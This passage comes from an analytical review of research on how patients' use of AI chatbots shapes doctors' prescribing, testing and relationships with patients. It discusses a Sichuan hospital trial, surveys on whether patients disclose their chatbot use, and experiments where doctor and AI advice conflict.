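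### Legal liability as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to developers' concern about lawsuits. A developer may face a claim if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, but the patient or the health system pays for a needless scan. As evidence they cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior. The version that applied during the trial includes protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A later statement, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, still lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of three goals.

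But preventing serious harm to users is another of those goals, and a developer who cared only about patients would also want its model to warn them against taking antibiotics on their own. In one example in the rules, someone gets dizzy on standing up. The approved answer explains the usual cause and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is frequent, but it does not suggest a test. The hospital's chatbot may not have been built on an OpenAI model, because a startup adapted it from a general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues do not name.

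Chen and colleagues also argue that the models' caution about medicines varies too much from one model to another to reflect only the medical evidence. This is a good reason to think developers' choices matter, but it does not show that fear of lawsuits drove those choices.

Other studies have also found that AI favours tests, but they do not show that it is generally cautious about medicines. In Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians*, 24 AI systems wrote treatment plans for 200 real American visits. The tests and referrals in the AI plans would have cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for those the doctors ordered. The AI systems also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines as the doctors did. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Yafei Si and colleagues, 2025), simulated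 patients consulted ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, 384 times. It recommended unnecessary tests in 91.9% of consultations and unnecessary medicines in 57.8%.

The American systems worked from clinical notes, so warnings about self-medication may have been less relevant for them than for a chatbot talking to a patient. This explanation does not apply to ERNIE Bot. A client who consults AI first is therefore likely to arrive with a recommendation for a test, whichever chatbot they used, but their wariness of medicines depends much more on the chatbot.

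### What changed in the clinic

Doctors prescribed less and tested more when patients had received the link. The last column of the table shows the estimated change among patients who used the chatbot.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Change among patients offered the chatbot | Estimated change among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
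| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

Both main changes match the chatbot's advice. Spending on medicines fell slightly and spending on tests may have risen, so total spending stayed about the same.

The changes in prescribing and testing are very unlikely to be chance, but some of the smaller results are less certain. Each doctor has habits, so 100 visits to one doctor provide less information than 100 visits to 100 doctors. Chen and colleagues did not account for this in their main estimates, because they had randomised each appointment separately, but they repeated the analysis with a standard correction called clustering. The results for prescribing and testing held up. The drop in return visits, already borderline, could then have been chance, as could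 the drop in spending on Western medicines once they adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

Some patients came more than once and had a link for one visit but not for another. When the researchers counted only each patient's first visit, prescriptions fell by 3.7 points and testing rose by 3.6, but the drop in antibiotics was no longer clear.

### From the offer to the user

Most people who received a link never used it, so the change across the whole group understates the effect on those who did. Of every 100 visits with a link, about 17 involved a patient who had used the chatbot, and about 4.6 fewer ended in a prescription than in 100 visits without a link. If the link made no difference in the other 83 visits, the entire drop came from the 17, which is a drop of about 27 percentage points among users (4.6 divided by 17). By the same calculation, 2.7 extra visits with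 a test per 100 become an increase of about 16 percentage points among users.

The researchers randomly chose which patients received a link. Comparing users with non-users could have been misleading, because younger, employed patients may be more likely to use the chatbot and may get fewer prescriptions anyway.

The estimate for users assumes that the link had no effect on people who didn't use it. The hospital sent them a separate message encouraging them to try the chatbot, and the trial's registration, Chen's *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (2025), describes prompting them to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. Some may have read this, skipped the chatbot and searched the web or asked a different AI. If that made non-users even 1 percentage point less likely to get a prescription, the estimate would drop from 27 points to about 22.

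The estimate is also surprisingly large. If it is right, more than a quarter of users went without a prescription they would otherwise have received, in most cases after a single reply from a chatbot. Even if chance were the only source of error, the true effect on users could be anywhere from about 19 to 34 percentage points for prescriptions and 7 to 25 for tests. These figures apply only to patients who would accept such an offer, and the 83% who ignored it might have reacted differently.

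### Which doctors changed

After the trial, Chen and colleagues asked the doctors about their attitudes to patients. Some said that medical knowledge patients had picked up elsewhere was "very helpful" to physicians. Some strongly agreed that patients should closely follow physicians' recommendations. The researchers' estimates imply these changes when patients had a link:

| Doctor's answer | Any prescription | Any diagnostic test |
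|---|---|---|
| Patients' outside knowledge is very helpful | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
| Any other answer | −3.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Strongly agrees that patients should follow recommendations | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Any other answer | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

The doctors who were most open to patients' knowledge changed far more than the rest. The averages imply that they handled about a fifth of the visits but ordered most of the extra tests. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among doctors who stressed their authority. That is too strong for prescriptions, because those doctors still prescribed to a smaller share of patients with a link than of patients without one. For tests, the difference between doctors who stressed authority and those who did not could be due to chance.

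Because the survey came after a month of visits with unusually well-prepared patients, those visits might have led doctors to find patients' knowledge helpful. Chen and colleagues also report no estimates clustered by doctor for these comparisons, even though the number of doctors matters more here than the number of visits.

Prescribing records from before the trial avoid the problem of timing. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed more of it than was typical in their department, and by 0.5 points among the others. The figures for antibiotics were 2.2 and 0.3. Doctors who seldom prescribe a drug have few prescriptions to cut, so the larger drops don't necessarily mean heavy prescribers are more willing to listen.

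Patients without a link to the chatbot got the same treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had one. The differences between exposed and unexposed doctors also disappeared as soon as the trial ended. Chen and colleagues conclude that the chatbot affected only the people who used it, so unequal use would lead directly to unequal benefits.

But the exposed doctors had little opportunity to learn, because the chatbot was used only 998 times, or fewer than nine times per doctor over the month. A doctor who sees that many clients in a day who have already consulted a chatbot might well change how they practise, for better or worse. The trial therefore cannot settle the earlier worry that experts will check less carefully as clients' chatbots become more reliable.

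The effect on patients may have lasted longer. When the researchers followed the same patients from October to December 2025, visits by those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, although chance could explain the difference. Their prescriptions had returned to normal. Some may have later consulted other chatbots, or they may have learned to ask for tests.

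### What patients and doctors reported

The researchers also asked patients about their visits, but only 13% replied, and patients offered the chatbot were less likely to reply than the others. Among respondents, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. They were also less likely to call communication very smooth, and 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors, intended compliance was 4.1 percentage points lower in the chatbot group, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in communication was borderline, and the evidence for a difference in satisfaction was weaker.

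The hospital's records, which covered every patient, showed no such change in what patients did. Those with a link were as likely as other patients to keep their appointments, buy prescribed medicines and complete the tests their doctors ordered. Survey answers about compliance may reflect patients' opinions of their doctors more than a plan to disobey. But the hospital could not see whether patients took their medicines at home.

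The doctors' replies are more representative, because 171 of the 179 answered. Among exposed doctors, 24.8% said that their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of unexposed doctors. Exposed doctors were more likely to report very smooth communication (36.7% against 30.6%), but less likely to call their patients very compliant. The difference in clarity amounts to about six doctors, and none of these comparisons is firm enough to show that doctors enjoyed these visits more than their patients did.

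Of the respondents who said they had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they had told their doctor. Even if survey respondents are unusually forthcoming, this is far more disclosure than the Adelaide doctor quoted in the first section had seen. But the hospital had provided this chatbot, and patients may be less willing to mention one they found themselves.

### Influence on decisions of unknown quality

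Nobody established what was wrong with these patients, so the trial can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Some of those who left without antibiotics presumably did not need them, and in those cases the chatbot may have helped correct the doctor, as the informed actors did in the earlier antibiotics experiment. Others may have missed a drug that would have helped. The extra tests may have found illnesses or wasted money. Chen and colleagues do not try to judge whether patients were better off overall.

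The trial is therefore strong evidence that a client's AI can influence an expert's decisions, but not that experts failed to correct its errors. It also doesn't establish how the influence worked. Chen and colleagues favour accommodation, meaning that patients asked for tests and receptive doctors ordered them. They acknowledge that doctors facing better-informed and less deferential patients may instead have ordered tests, possibly without being asked, to protect themselves in case of a dispute.

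They argue against defensive testing as the explanation because the increase came mainly from doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge, not from those who stressed their own authority. This is reasonable, since a doctor worried about disputes would probably find informed patients a nuisance. However, the argument relies on attitudes that the doctors reported afterwards, and the difference between the authority groups could be due to chance. Accommodation is still a slightly more likely explanation than defensive testing.

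Doctors could also have ordered more tests because patients gave them better information. A patient who has already described a chest pain to a chatbot may describe it more precisely to the doctor, which could give the doctor a good reason to order a test. Prescriptions could have fallen because patients declined medicines, even if the doctors' opinions didn't change. Nobody recorded the consultations, and the survey asked doctors about their patients in general, not about what the doctors had believed in a particular case.

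The length of visits might have offered a clue, since giving in to a request is usually quicker than discussing it. Chen registered visit length as a primary outcome, but the 2026 paper gives only the hospital's overall average. The match between the chatbot's advice and the doctors' decisions is striking, but the researchers had not publicly predicted it, since the registration did not specify the direction of any effect.

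Miao and Wang will be better able to judge whether doctors decide well, because they have chosen the quality of the AI advice their actors bring. A panel of specialists could also review a sample of the Sichuan records without knowing which patients had received a link. The panel could at least estimate how many of the extra tests were worth doing.

### Nine minutes with a specialist

Patients at the Sichuan hospital book directly with a specialist, without a family doctor to refer them or explain their condition. They rarely see the same specialist repeatedly, and an average visit lasts about nine minutes. A chatbot may have more influence there than in a country where patients have a regular doctor they trust. In a nine-minute visit, ordering a blood test is also much easier than explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

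A longer relationship could make it easier or harder for a doctor to disagree with a patient. A family doctor who knows the patient can disagree with less risk of offence, and can suggest waiting a week. But that doctor has more to lose if the patient leaves for another practice.

The drop in prescriptions may be particularly hard to reproduce elsewhere. At this hospital 87% of visits ended in a prescription, and Chinese hospitals sell most medicines themselves, so prescriptions had a lot of room to fall. Chen and colleagues argue that profit was not the main motive for prescribing, because the hospital sells medicines without a markup and does not link doctors' pay to drug sales.

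Pressure for more tests seems more likely to appear in other countries, because so many AI models recommend them. In the American comparison described by Stanford Health Policy, doctors ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, but all 24 AI systems recommended testing in those visits. An American patient who consults AI first may therefore arrive expecting a test when the doctor would not have ordered any.

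## Surveys and interviews with doctors, teachers and their clients

Hospital records show what a doctor ordered but not what the doctor thought of the patient's request. Researchers can ask doctors about that in surveys and interviews, and can ask patients what they didn't tell the doctor. Two decades before chatbots, researchers were asking both questions about patients who had searched the web.

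### Requests that doctors thought were wrong

*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey mailed to 2,000 randomly chosen American physicians between November 2000 and February 2001. Of the 1,050 who completed it, 85% had seen a patient bring information from the internet to a visit. To limit selective memory, the researchers asked a random half of the sample only about the most recent such visit, and 430 physicians described one.

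The doctors judged the information at least somewhat accurate in about three-quarters of these visits. Nearly all the patients (90%) wanted the doctor's opinion of what they had found. Some also wanted a change of medication (31%), a test (26%) or a referral (13%). The doctors did everything the patient wanted in 23% of visits and part of it in 59%. They were more likely to refuse when they thought the request was wrong for the patient's health, but even then they usually granted part of it.

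| Doctor's view of the request | Did it completely | Did it partly | Did not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for the patient's health | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Not appropriate | 4% | 59% | 37% |

The bottom row is unusually direct evidence of accommodation. The doctors said that the request was inappropriate, so the 63% who complied at least partly had not been persuaded by it. But a doctor who discussed a printout and then refused the drug might reasonably have answered "partly", because the patient had wanted an opinion as well as a prescription. Accommodation in the full sense therefore happened in at least 4% and at most 63% of these visits, and the survey can't narrow the range.

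Doctors said that the relationship had got worse in 27% of the visits in which they refused a patient's request, 6% of those in which they partly complied, and none of those in which they did everything the patient asked. They also felt that the visit had been made less efficient in 59% of the cases in which they refused and 27% of those in which they complied fully. Murray and colleagues conclude that doctors seem to give in to inappropriate requests to protect the relationship or to save time. The figures are consistent with this conclusion, but they show only an association, and patients who ask for something unsuitable may be harder to get on with whatever the doctor does.

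Seventeen percent of the doctors felt that the patient was challenging their authority. Of these doctors, 35% reported a worse relationship with the patient, compared with 3% of those who did not feel challenged. Yet feeling challenged did not predict whether a doctor would refuse the patient's request once the researchers had taken other factors into account. Doctors were more likely to refuse if they thought the request inappropriate or the information inaccurate, or if they worked in a medical specialty such as cardiology instead of primary care or surgery.

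By their own account, these doctors refused because of what the patient was asking for, and wounded pride only made the visit less pleasant. If so, a doctor who feels challenged will still point out the error, but the patient may be less willing to accept the correction. That account is a little flattering to the doctors, though, and a doctor who resented a request would also find it easier to remember it as inappropriate.

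Later surveys found similarly mixed opinions. In *Consulting "Dr. Google"*, a survey of 92 Brazilian doctors, 85% agreed at least partly that online health information causes unnecessary fear, and 55% that it gives patients more confidence and control when they talk to their doctor. Only 31% thought it encouraged patients to follow their doctor's advice. A review of such studies, *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, found that doctors think the internet makes patients more engaged but also leads some to disregard medical advice.

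### What patients who searched the web told their doctors

Many patients did not tell their doctors about their online searches. *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Tan and Goonawardene, 2017) reviewed 18 studies published between 2003 and 2015. In a Saudi outpatient clinic, 72.5% of the patients who had searched before their visit discussed their findings with the doctor. In an Italian survey, only 25% of the adults who searched for health information had discussed it with their GP.

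Culture may explain some of that gap, but the two groups also differed in when they searched. The Saudi patients had searched just before a visit, while the Italians had looked up health matters at any time, perhaps with no appointment planned. The newer figures on chatbots have the same problem.

Patients who didn't tell the doctor their source still used what they had read. Some asked extra questions or suggested a diagnosis, while others silently checked the doctor's advice against what they had found. A doctor can correct a suggestion without knowing its source, but can't answer an objection that the patient never raises.

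Patients most often kept silent because they feared the doctor would feel challenged or insulted. Some had already met resistance, such as curt answers or dismissal of anything found online. Others worried about embarrassing themselves by explaining what they had found badly, or about taking up the doctor's time. In a Taiwanese study of cancer patients, respect for the doctor's authority made people especially careful not to offend. These findings suggest that the patient who brought Hsu 15 pages of ChatGPT output was not typical.

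Tan and Goonawardene also looked at which responses preserved trust. In a telephone survey of 3,209 American adults, bringing information to the doctor tended to help the relationship if the doctor communicated well and did not appear threatened. American rheumatology patients and their doctors were more satisfied with the appointment when they discussed the patient's internet findings. Patients were more willing to speak up when the doctor asked first, or when a relative was in the room.

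In a Vienna interview study of 26 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, those who already had a good relationship with their doctor mostly judged the doctor's reaction to their searching positively, even when the doctor was evasive or openly critical. This is encouraging for doctors who need to correct a mistake. It also makes the other results harder to interpret, because a good relationship may lead to friendly discussions as well as result from them.

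### How many patients tell their doctor about a chatbot

The highest rate of patients not telling their doctor they had used AI comes from a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026). It covered 1,044 adults in March and April, recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "No" when asked whether they had told their doctor.

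Wójcik and colleagues warn against treating the share who answered "No" as the share of patients who hid something during a consultation, because the survey didn't establish that a consultation took place. Some of those who answered "No" had at some point cancelled a visit because AI told them they didn't need one. But the share answering "No" was similar whether or not people reported doing that (79% to 87%), so cancelled visits probably explain only a small part of the "No" answers. Recruitment may matter more, since the first author had an Instagram account about AI and 84% of respondents had used AI for health, far more than in surveys of the general public.

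*Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports a related survey of health consumers in Saudi Arabia, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports one of American adolescents and young adults. Phreesia, which sells patient-intake software to clinics, has published a figure for American patients without saying how many it surveyed.

| Who was asked | What they had not done | Share |
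|---|---|---|
| Polish adults who had used AI before a visit | Told a doctor about it | 82.5% |
| Saudi health consumers | Told a clinician about their AI use | 66.3% |
| Young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice | Told anyone about it | 63.3% |
| American patients who use AI for health | Told their doctor what the chatbot said | 48% |

These percentages can't be averaged because the questions differ. The young Americans were asked about telling anyone, including friends and parents. Many of them may also have had no doctor to tell, since only 21% of everyone in that survey had discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months. The Sichuan patients were far more open, but their hospital provided the chatbot.

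A much-quoted American figure comes from Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthcare providers. It found that more than one in five patients have hidden AI use from their doctor and nearly another quarter would do so. Zocdoc, which runs a service for booking medical appointments, does not make clear whether these are shares of all patients or only of those who use AI. Only about one in four patients surveyed had asked AI a health question, so if the figure covers all patients, roughly four in five AI users had hidden their use, much as in Poland. If it covers only AI users, most of them had not hidden their use.

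Not mentioning AI use is also different from hiding it. A patient who asked ChatGPT about a rash but had forgotten doing so by the appointment wouldn't tell the doctor, but probably wouldn't say they had hidden it either.

Patients' reasons for not telling doctors about their use of AI are much the same as they were for web searches. Among the Polish respondents who had not told a doctor and had not cancelled a visit because of AI, 86% gave fear of a negative reaction as a reason and 75% did not want to undermine the doctor's authority. In Zocdoc's survey, 39% of patients worried that the doctor would judge them, and 31% that the doctor would dismiss them. Some people use a chatbot for privacy. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults use one to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about.

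Patients who do tell their doctor what they learned from AI seldom describe a bad reaction. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 people who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor chose the description that best fitted the doctor's response. Fifty-eight percent chose collaborative, meaning that the doctor suggested looking at the information together, 24% chose neutral, 5.7% dismissive and 2.7% defensive. Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals, reports a similar figure in *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*, where just under 60% of patients said that clinicians engaged openly with what they brought.

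The Saudi consumers reported a less welcoming response from clinicians. About a third had told a clinician that they used AI, and roughly half of those got no comment. The rest were more often warned against it than encouraged. But the question was about using AI in general, and a doctor who disapproves of chatbots can still be willing to discuss a particular answer.

Zocdoc concludes that patients' fears of telling their doctor they used AI are largely unfounded, since 77% of the providers it surveyed felt positively about patients using AI for medical questions. The experiences of patients who spoke up are not a fair test of those fears. In the studies that Tan and Goonawardene reviewed, patients watched how their doctor behaved before deciding whether to mention the internet. If chatbot users do the same, those who speak up mostly have receptive doctors, and those who stay silent may be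 right to expect a worse reaction from theirs. A doctor who routinely asks every patient about AI can also hear from some who would otherwise have stayed silent.

### Does using AI make patients trust doctors more?

The most encouraging findings on trust come from a Chinese study. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) began with interviews of 48 adults who had used AI to make sense of symptoms. Most said that it had strengthened their trust in doctors, or at least not weakened it. Some said that AI helped them understand a doctor's brief or technical explanation afterwards, and a few became less suspicious that the doctor was prescribing too much. Others trusted the doctor more because the AI had reached the same conclusion.

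One interviewee with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI corrected this guess by identifying recent meals as the likelier cause, and the physician later gave the same diagnosis. The interviewee accepted it more readily because they had heard it twice.

Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 people who had both consulted AI about symptoms and seen a health professional in the previous six months. People who rated the AI's explanations more highly also tended to trust physicians more (a correlation of 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also more likely to say that the AI had agreed with their doctor and had helped them understand the diagnosis. Both answers were associated with greater trust in physicians.

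This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Everyone in the survey used AI, so it can't show whether users trust doctors more than non-users do. It relates trust in doctors to how good people think AI is, not to how often they use it. Respondents could also have consulted AI about one illness and seen a doctor about another. All the answers came from one questionnaire, made up mostly of statements to agree or disagree with. People who tend to agree with statements, or who trust most sources of advice, would produce a positive correlation even if AI had no effect on anyone. The analysis did not adjust for age, education or health.

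Another problem with using trust as a measure of success is that if patients place more trust in a doctor who agrees with the AI, they will do so even when both are wrong. A doctor who adopts a chatbot's mistake would then gain trust, at least until the treatment fails.

Disagreement had the opposite effect in one of the interviews. An AI suggested that a participant's radiating pain might be shingles. The first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination as well. Another physician later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, no breast disease was found, and the participant trusted the first physician less. Yet checking for a second explanation was reasonable, and doctors are supposed to do so to avoid anchoring on the first. Ding and Wang treat the case as a rare exception. It was rare among these 48 people, but two-thirds of them were 25 or younger, and they mostly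 asked about minor complaints.

Another interview shows how hard it is to judge a doctor's response from the patient's account. A participant with inflamed gums and a fear of extractions had learned from AI that rinsing out the infected area might help. The dentist first recommended extracting the tooth, then agreed to try rinsing when the participant asked about it. Perhaps the dentist had not known about the fear and now chose the better treatment for this patient, or perhaps the dentist still preferred extraction but gave in. The participant did not report what happened to the tooth.

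Many of the interviewees passed off what they had learned from AI as their own thoughts. One avoided mentioning AI in case the doctor took it as a lack of trust and treated them differently. Those who did mention AI generally got fuller explanations.

### Psychiatrists who meet AI as a rival

In late 2025, the Korean Neuropsychiatric Association emailed its members a survey with three open questions about generative AI, and 311 psychiatrists gave at least one usable answer. Kim, An and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers into themes in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*.

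Some psychiatrists described smoother visits. One patient regularly discussed worries with an AI, then brought a summary to the clinic and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist thought this made good use of a short appointment. Another patient came for treatment because an AI had advised it. A third, who had rarely confided in anyone, talked more openly in treatment after practising with a chatbot.

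In other visits, patients used the chatbot as a rival source of advice. They checked the psychiatrist's advice against it, asked for drugs it had recommended, or compared the therapist's replies with its own. One psychiatrist met a patient who was angry with another doctor because ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis. The other doctor turned out to be right. ChatGPT had based its diagnosis on the patient's account, which included only the symptoms the patient acknowledged.

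That case shows that chatbots in psychiatry are limited because they rely on what the patient reports. A patient with mania may not think of sleeping three hours a night as a symptom and so may not mention it, whereas a psychiatrist can notice how fast the patient is talking or ask the family. But the patient sees only that the chatbot listened to everything they said and the psychiatrist contradicted it.

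The Korean answers can't show how common either kind of visit is, because respondents were asked for a "memorable" event, and a patient who shouts about ChatGPT is more memorable than one who uses it to look up a side effect. Psychiatric patients may also be unusually vulnerable to an adviser that tends to agree with them. Several psychiatrists worried that chatbots could reinforce delusions. Kim and colleagues found that most of the trouble arose when patients used AI heavily or let it interpret their condition for them, while light use usually seemed to help.

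Doctors in Saudi Arabia were also divided. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians from all specialties, two-thirds of whom had met patients who had consulted AI. About 40% of all respondents thought that AI had a positive effect on their relationship with patients, and 78% saw risks in self-diagnosis. These opinions are partly expectations, because they include the third who had never met such a patient. Most of the doctors who had met such patients said that these patients made consultations longer and challenged their decisions.

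### What doctors cannot report

In Zocdoc's survey, 83% of providers said they had needed to correct misinformation that a patient got from AI. This is the share of providers who have corrected at least one such error, so it doesn't show what share of errors they catch. If two doctors each saw 20 patients with a wrong belief from a chatbot, and one corrected 18 of them while the other corrected 2, both doctors would count toward the 83%.

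The second doctor would not necessarily feel less competent than the first, because doctors don't know which errors they missed. They may find out if the patient comes back with worse symptoms, but many patients recover anyway or go elsewhere. So if doctors were asked how often they fail to correct a patient's mistaken belief, even honest answers would be too low.

Zocdoc's survey also found that 72% of providers say they can tell when a patient has consulted AI, according to the health-technology news site HIT Consultant. Doctors may well recognise a patient who uses unusual medical terms or reads from a phone. But they don't find out about the patients who successfully hide their AI use, so they can keep believing they are good at spotting it however many they miss. Adam Rodman, a Boston internist whom Zocdoc interviewed, more often notices patients attributing what AI told them to some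 other source.

Recordings of consultations would avoid several of these problems. Written online consultations already leave transcripts, which researchers could search for patients who mention AI to see whether the doctor asks further questions, disputes the AI's suggestion or simply agrees. A panel of other doctors could then judge whether the suggestion was right. The transcripts would still miss patients who didn't mention their use of AI, unless researchers also asked patients about it afterwards. The doctor's written replies may also be more polite than what the doctor believed.

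### Teachers, pupils and parents

All these surveys and interviews concern healthcare, and their percentages should not be applied to schools. A teacher usually sees the same pupils several times a week and sets work that can reveal a misunderstanding. If a chatbot has convinced a pupil that heavier objects always fall faster, the mistake may well show up in the next test. A doctor who misses a patient's mistake may never see that patient again. Teachers could therefore be better able than doctors to discover an error they missed at first.

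Teachers would have more trouble identifying the source of a pupil's misconception. Pupils believed that heavier objects fall faster long before chatbots existed, and a teacher who finds this belief in an exercise book can't tell whether the pupil got it from AI, a friend or common sense. A survey asking teachers how many misconceptions their pupils get from AI would therefore mostly collect guesses. Opinion surveys on whether AI is good for learning would not answer the question either. Researchers could instead ask pupils to save their chatbot conversations, then compare the chatbot's mistakes with those in the pupils' later work.

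A head teacher can count parents' letters of complaint and may recognise the style of one written by AI, especially if it cites laws that don't apply to schools. But the head can't tell from the letter whether AI gave the parent the grievance or only the wording. A parent who was already sure that the school had treated a child unfairly, and used AI to write three pages about it, does not hold a seeded belief in the sense used for patients, though the school may take just as long to answer the letter.

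A pupil who disputes a mark because of a chatbot's opinion is closer to the patient with a printout. The teacher can say whether the mark changed, and Murray's question about the most recent occasion would work well here. Asking whether the teacher thought the request was justified, as Murray's survey did, would be even more informative, because a teacher who raised the mark but thought the increase undeserved has accommodated the pupil.

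### Why the hopeful and worrying findings differ

Much of the disagreement among the medical findings comes from who was asked, and in particular from who had no chance to answer.

| Finding | Who reported it | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate AI highly also trust doctors more | Chinese AI users who had recently seen a health professional | People who had stopped going |
| Most doctors respond collaboratively | Patients who chose to mention AI | Patients who expected a bad reaction and kept quiet |
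| AI can become a rival to the doctor | Korean psychiatrists describing memorable events | Uneventful visits |
| Patients who consult AI take up more time | Saudi and American clinicians who had noticed the AI use | Visits in which the patient hid it |

The first kind of omission is probably the most serious, because a survey that recruits people in a waiting room, or requires a recent visit, leaves out many of the people the chatbot influenced most. Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, a report on Gallup's poll, says that 46% of respondents felt more confident talking to a medical professional because of AI, but that 14% had skipped a visit. Among the Saudi consumers, 22% had put off seeing a doctor because AI reassured them.

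In the Turkish study *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who had been diagnosed with cancer in the past six months and had used a chatbot since. One had learned of the cancer by uploading a biopsy report. The participants compared the chatbot's answers with their doctor's, and found that AI calmed them only for a while, whereas the doctor's explanation reassured them for longer. But all 20 were attending an oncology clinic for treatment or follow-up, and the interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of them. Joe Riley, the leukaemia patient mentioned earlier, could not have been in such a sample while he was refusing treatment.

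Alemdar and colleagues tried to limit the pressure on patients to be polite by inviting criticism and having other researchers analyse the transcripts. Some participants did admit to hiding their chatbot use for fear of being judged. Still, patients may have been reluctant to tell an oncologist that they found ChatGPT more convincing.

Differences in who was asked do not fully explain the contrast, because it also appears within a single survey. Across all visits, the American doctors in 2001 were fairly positive about patients who brought internet printouts. Thirty-eight percent said the information had improved the relationship, and only 8% said it had made it worse. The overall result was positive because the doctors found most requests acceptable. When they thought a request was inappropriate, 25% reported a worse relationship, compared with 1% in the other visits.

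Chatbots may produce the same pattern. If most of what patients bring is right or harmless, most visits will go smoothly, patients will hear the doctor confirm what the AI said, and both sides will tell researchers that AI has been good for the relationship. A survey of visits in general will include few in which the AI was wrong, and only those visits test whether the patient will accept a correction. If Ding and Wang had asked only about visits in which the doctor contradicted the AI, they would probably have found less trust in doctors and more cases like the shingles one.

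## Experiments on clients: whether they accept the expert's correction

When an expert spots an AI's error and explains it, the correction works only if the client accepts it. Experiments can test directly whether clients do, because researchers can create a disagreement between the AI and the expert and randomly choose who encounters it. Most of the experiments below asked people to imagine being patients whose doctor disagreed with an AI. None involved pupils or parents.

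### A radiologist who wants less testing than the AI

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan to screen for lung cancer. Each read a report on a small lung nodule and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. For a 7 mm nodule, the risk of cancer was 1–2% and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. For a 9 mm nodule, the risk was 5–15% and the advice was an immediate, more detailed scan. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions, then asked which scan they would choose and what they thought of the radiologist.

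| Advice in the report | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the immediate scan | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 37% | 7.45 |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 37% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist: scan now. AI: wait | 4.63 | 64% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: scan now | 4.01 | 52% | 6.82 |

On average, participants rated the radiologist lower only when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. In that case, they were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. It made no clear difference when the AI agreed with the radiologist.

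When the radiologist advised waiting but the AI recommended an immediate scan, 52% of participants chose the scan. Only 37% chose it when nobody contradicted the radiologist's advice to wait, so the AI's disagreement changed the choice of about 15% of participants. The radiologist still had more influence than the AI, since 64% chose the scan when only the radiologist recommended it.

Agreement with the radiologist also depended on participants' general attitudes to treatment. Madanay and colleagues distinguished maximizers (40% of the sample), who leaned towards taking action and doing everything possible, from minimizers (19%), who leaned towards waiting and doing only what is necessary. Compared with people in between, maximizers agreed more with a radiologist who wanted more testing than the AI, by 0.82 points on the six-point scale, and less with one who wanted less testing, by 0.47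 points. Minimizers agreed less with the radiologist who wanted more testing, but did not clearly agree more with the one who wanted less. Perhaps they trusted the AI more, or the mention of cancer frightened them too. With only about 75 minimizers in each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest preference.

The experiment had no version in which both the radiologist and the AI recommended the immediate scan, so it can't show how many people the radiologist talked out of having one. Detjen, Densky and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?*, made that comparison with 339 people who imagined being screened for breast cancer. When the AI and the physician both recommended a biopsy, 99% chose to have one. When the AI recommended it but the physician advised against it, 66% did, so the physician's advice changed the decision of about a third of participants.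 When only the physician recommended it, 97% chose a biopsy, so the AI's reassurance had much less effect.

Participants in that experiment generally trusted physicians more than AI, and Detjen and colleagues attribute their choices to risk aversion. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies with a similar pattern. People were more reluctant to follow an AI rather than a human when the news was good, especially if they were anxious about their health. A doctor can therefore probably overrule a chatbot's "it's nothing" more easily than its "get this checked". In the American comparison described earlier, AI systems recommended more tests than doctors ordered, so doctors will often have to argue for less testing, the correction patients seem least willing to accept.

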